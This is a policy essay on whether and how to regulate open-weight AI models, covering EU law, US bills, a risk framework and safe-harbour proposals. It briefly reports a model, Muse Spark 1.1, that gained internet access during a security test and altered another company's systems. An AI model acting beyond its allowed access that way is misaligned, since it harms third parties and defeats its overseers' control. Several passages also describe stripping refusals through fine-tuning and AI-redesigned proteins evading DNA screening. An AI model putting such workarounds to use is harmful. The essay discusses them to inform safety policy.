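Outside reviewers with security clearances could examine the evidence but not tell the public what they saw, and the government would probably choose who got a clearance. Even so, they could confirm that a threat was real or report that an agency had exaggerated it. *The Progressive*'s editors had no such independent assessment of the secret evidence against them.

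Delaying disclosure works poorly for the standards that government uses, since developers need to know them before they train a model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the 40-bit limit on encryption, while officials kept their methods of assessment secret. She would let officials classify specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. This would meet most of the critics' demands without publishing any test questions.

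Congress may soon make the issue more pressing. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, no text was public. The right to challenge a decision would be of little use to a developer who could not find out what standard its model had failed.

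## What do advocates propose instead?

Most advocates of open models want some rules. The signatories of the 2024 joint letter wanted the government to respond to particular harms, using existing laws first. Others who value openness would also require safety tests before a powerful model is published. The two groups disagree mainly about whether such tests would still allow open publication, and Congress is now considering bills that would force a decision on that question.

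### Acting on the harm instead of the model

The simplest alternative is to punish whoever does the harm. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers commits the same crime with an open model, a closed one or none. An employer whose hiring tool rejects people because of their race breaks civil rights law, no matter who trained the model. Under this approach, the law doesn't have to define an "open model", and honest developers don't have to apply for permission.

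Lawmakers can fill gaps the same way. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The law covers images made on a private copy of an image model once someone publishes them, but police can't enforce the criminal ban against an offender they can't identify.

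Other controls apply at a later step that an attacker can't easily skip. Someone who wants to build a virus from a computer file normally has to order pieces of DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms, check the customer's identity, and refuse a suspicious order. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that institutions with federal research money buy only from companies that screen. It also proposed that those companies share information about suspicious customers, which would make it harder to split an order among several sellers.

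DNA screening needs updating as AI improves. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them, and that updated software caught most but not all. Hacking has no checkpoint like the DNA company, since an attacker may need only a model and a computer. Punishment also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### What an open developer can't do after release

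Many safety rules assume that the developer still controls the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't monitor users, block them or withdraw their copies. It can still test the model before release, document it, report incidents it hears about, and offer a repaired version.

California's SB 1047 shows how much the wording of a duty matters. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. It required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics of early drafts pointed out that nobody could do this for downloaded copies, and Wiener limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

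The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that a model, or a modified version of it, would not cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model became responsible for the result. The original developer therefore remained responsible for cheaper changes, including the removal of safeguards, which costs little. Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a perfect outcome, but a cautious lawyer might still have advised against publishing a model.

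Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, so the veto settled little about open weights. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026, and his agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

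The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, raises the same problem again. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut down their systems, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If that duty covered downloaded copies, nobody could lawfully publish a covered model. If it covered only systems the developer runs, an open developer could comply easily, but a shutdown order would not stop copies run by others.

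### The November 2026 framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the open-model developer Z.AI, would have developers do the main safety work before release. It is voluntary and covers only open models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four things together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what the model makes possible, and how well society could absorb the harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three outweigh the fourth, so better DNA screening could make the same model safer to publish.

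The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the developer publishes the weights, because the remaining risk is acceptable even for versions that someone has maliciously fine-tuned.
- Yellow: the developer restricts or staggers access. It might start with vetted researchers, approve individual downloads, or offer hosted access while it studies the model.
- Red: the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

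The framework doesn't turn the four judgements into a formula, so two developers could reasonably place the same model in different zones.

To choose a zone, the developer has to fine-tune its own model for harmful tasks, edit the weights and change the activations, then measure what the altered model can do. Ordinary tests measure only how the model behaves with its safeguards on. Tse and colleagues want developers to plan for the most capable version that a well-resourced group could produce.

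Staged release gives defenders time, but it does not make the final release safer unless something changes in the meantime. The framework cites Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 but gives no tampering test results for that model.

Few developers do the kind of testing the framework recommends. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

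### Do any safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Most safeguards added after the main training do not survive attempts to remove them. Tse and colleagues report that an attacker can even get a model to write the training examples that undo its own refusals. Tests of these safeguards can also lead reviewers to overestimate them. Larger models may need better protection, because stripping their safeguards increases their dangerous abilities more than it does in smaller models.

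Filtering the training data has the best record, because fine-tuning can't restore knowledge that the model never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which the framework cites, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material useful for biological weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, and showed no measured loss of unrelated abilities.

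This is evidence that a safeguard can last, but only for one kind of knowledge in small models. A state with its own biologists and data could also train the model for longer than the researchers did. Other ideas, such as encrypting the weights so that the model runs only with authorisation, remain unproven at the scale of leading models.

### Where the openness camp divides

Some opponents of a ban on open models, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, want mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model. The companies behind the July 2026 industry letter were more wary of new limits. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026).

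Advocates fear that requiring approval before release would end open publication, partly because of the cost and delay, which large companies can bear more easily. The deeper difficulty is deciding which version to test. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests as released but only 2% after an afternoon of fine-tuning (both numbers are invented). If examiners test the released version, it passes, but the result is weak evidence of how the versions criminals use will behave. If they test the fine-tuned version, which refuses almost nothing, it can pass only if it lacks the dangerous ability.

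Under the second test, a very capable general model might never qualify, which would amount to a ban at the frontier. Better filtering could change this by removing a dangerous ability while leaving the rest of the model strong, and could do so more easily for biology than for hacking.

### Should open models face the same review?

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University makes the fullest case for treating open and closed models equally. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) starts with risks that don't involve criminals. During a security test, a contractor's mistake gave Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing its weights should exempt version 1.2 from the review that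 version 1.1 would face.

That argument is persuasive because an ordinary business that downloads a model needs to know whether the model is likely to attack a stranger's website, and most businesses won't remove its safeguards. MacCarthy adds that closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation, but this point is weaker because the developer of a closed model can block the customer responsible.

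If models can fail a review, the government also needs a way to keep those models out of use. MacCarthy would have it act against hosting sites and cloud companies, and compares this to gun control, which can improve safety even though some criminals still get guns. The approach should work fairly well for a model that needs a rack of expensive chips, but much less well for one that runs on a laptop and spreads through file-sharing.

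Open and closed models could go through the same review but be held to different standards. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban but expects open weights to need different safety rules. Tse and colleagues similarly want stricter limits on dangerous abilities in open models. Both positions are compatible with testing every highly capable model, but open developers would face a harder test.

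### The rules in force

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must normally give technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence that restricts use, as Meta's Llama licence does, doesn't qualify.

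A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption from documentation. The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the largest Chinese training runs known by October 2026 used about twice that. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, test it against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, whether or not the weights are public. These duties apply to foreign developers who put a model on the European market, but they would be difficult to enforce against a company with no European business.

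Someone who modifies a model becomes its legal "provider" only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person most responsible for making a model dangerous would usually not have a provider's duties.

American federal policy has mostly encouraged publication. The Action Plan let developers decide whether to release weights and proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. The voluntary review that the White House set up in August 2026 exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

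In September, Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill appears to be the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Such a law would help American publishers without giving them new safety duties.

### The bills before Congress

An earlier proposal, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would apply directly to open models because it defines deployment to include releasing an open-source system. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to submit to Department of Energy tests before deployment, with steep daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into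 frontier AI*.

Three newer bills were under discussion in December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, is the least prescriptive of these proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. It treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment. The developer of a new model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on it, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment, no later than it releases the weights. Releasing the weights of an existing closed model could require another report.

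Heavier duties would depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need assessments by a licensed outside organisation at least every six months. Most universities and small companies would be exempt from these duties.

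Parts of the July text suit open developers. It requires security only for "nonpublic" weights, so it does not forbid publication. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning about it, so they don't have to monitor every user. But the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop deploying a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that order would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

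The bill also wouldn't cover many of the models that worry people most, since the Chinese open models released by late October all seem to fall below its threshold. If training keeps becoming more efficient, the threshold would need to fall, but the regulator could only raise it.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised FRONTIER without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. Her changes expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

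SAFE AI would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and by letting the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For an open model, much would depend on whether the developer remained liable after someone else altered the weights. The sponsors are still seeking comments, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so they could still settle this in the text.

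(Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill, also called the SAFE AI Act, that would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Without an exception for research, it could catch the tools that people use to test whether an open model's safeguards last.)

Openness advocates have most reason to fear MONITOR, the bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Publishing weights is a release in the ordinary sense, so open developers would presumably need permission to publish them, which raises the same free speech questions as any licence to publish.

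| Rule or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it would require of someone publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most open models | In force | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | Also documentation, risk testing and reduction, incident reports and security |
| AI Action Plan | Federal policy since July 2025 | Nothing |
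| Federal voluntary review | In operation | Apparently nothing for lower-cost open models |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Apparently advanced in September | Apparently nothing, since it promotes American open models |
| FRONTIER | Introduced in July, since revised | A public risk report by the time of release above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and audits for large developers |
| SAFE AI | Discussion draft | Government testing and safety standards before release |
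| MONITOR | Introduced on 3 December | Government approval before release |

Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a Republican president could veto what they pass.

### Safe harbours and public money

A safe harbour protects a company from a legal penalty if it follows set practices. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm. The obvious safe harbour for open developers would limit their liability for what strangers do with altered weights, provided they had tested the model's resistance to tampering and published the results. This protection would give developers a reason to test, but if the required tests were weak, victims would lose a legal claim and gain little safety.

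The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving leading laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular. The evaluators would still have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards removed, though they could judge an older model more easily if comparable ones were already public.

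Hedlin proposes that the government promise a fixed sum to any American laboratory that delivers an open model meeting set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares, but laboratories could use the promise to raise money from investors. Hedlin also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Closed laboratories, under Hedlin's proposal, would sell open laboratories the right to train on their models' outputs.

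This could improve safety without requiring a licence to publish, because a developer that failed the standards would lose the payment but keep the right to release its model. It would not stop a reckless developer who didn't need the money. Hedlin thinks the commitment must be tens of billions of dollars, many times what Nagle and Yue estimate open models directly save users in a year. Use has grown a lot since that estimate, but spending on that scale would still have to be justified mostly by research, security and less dependence on China.
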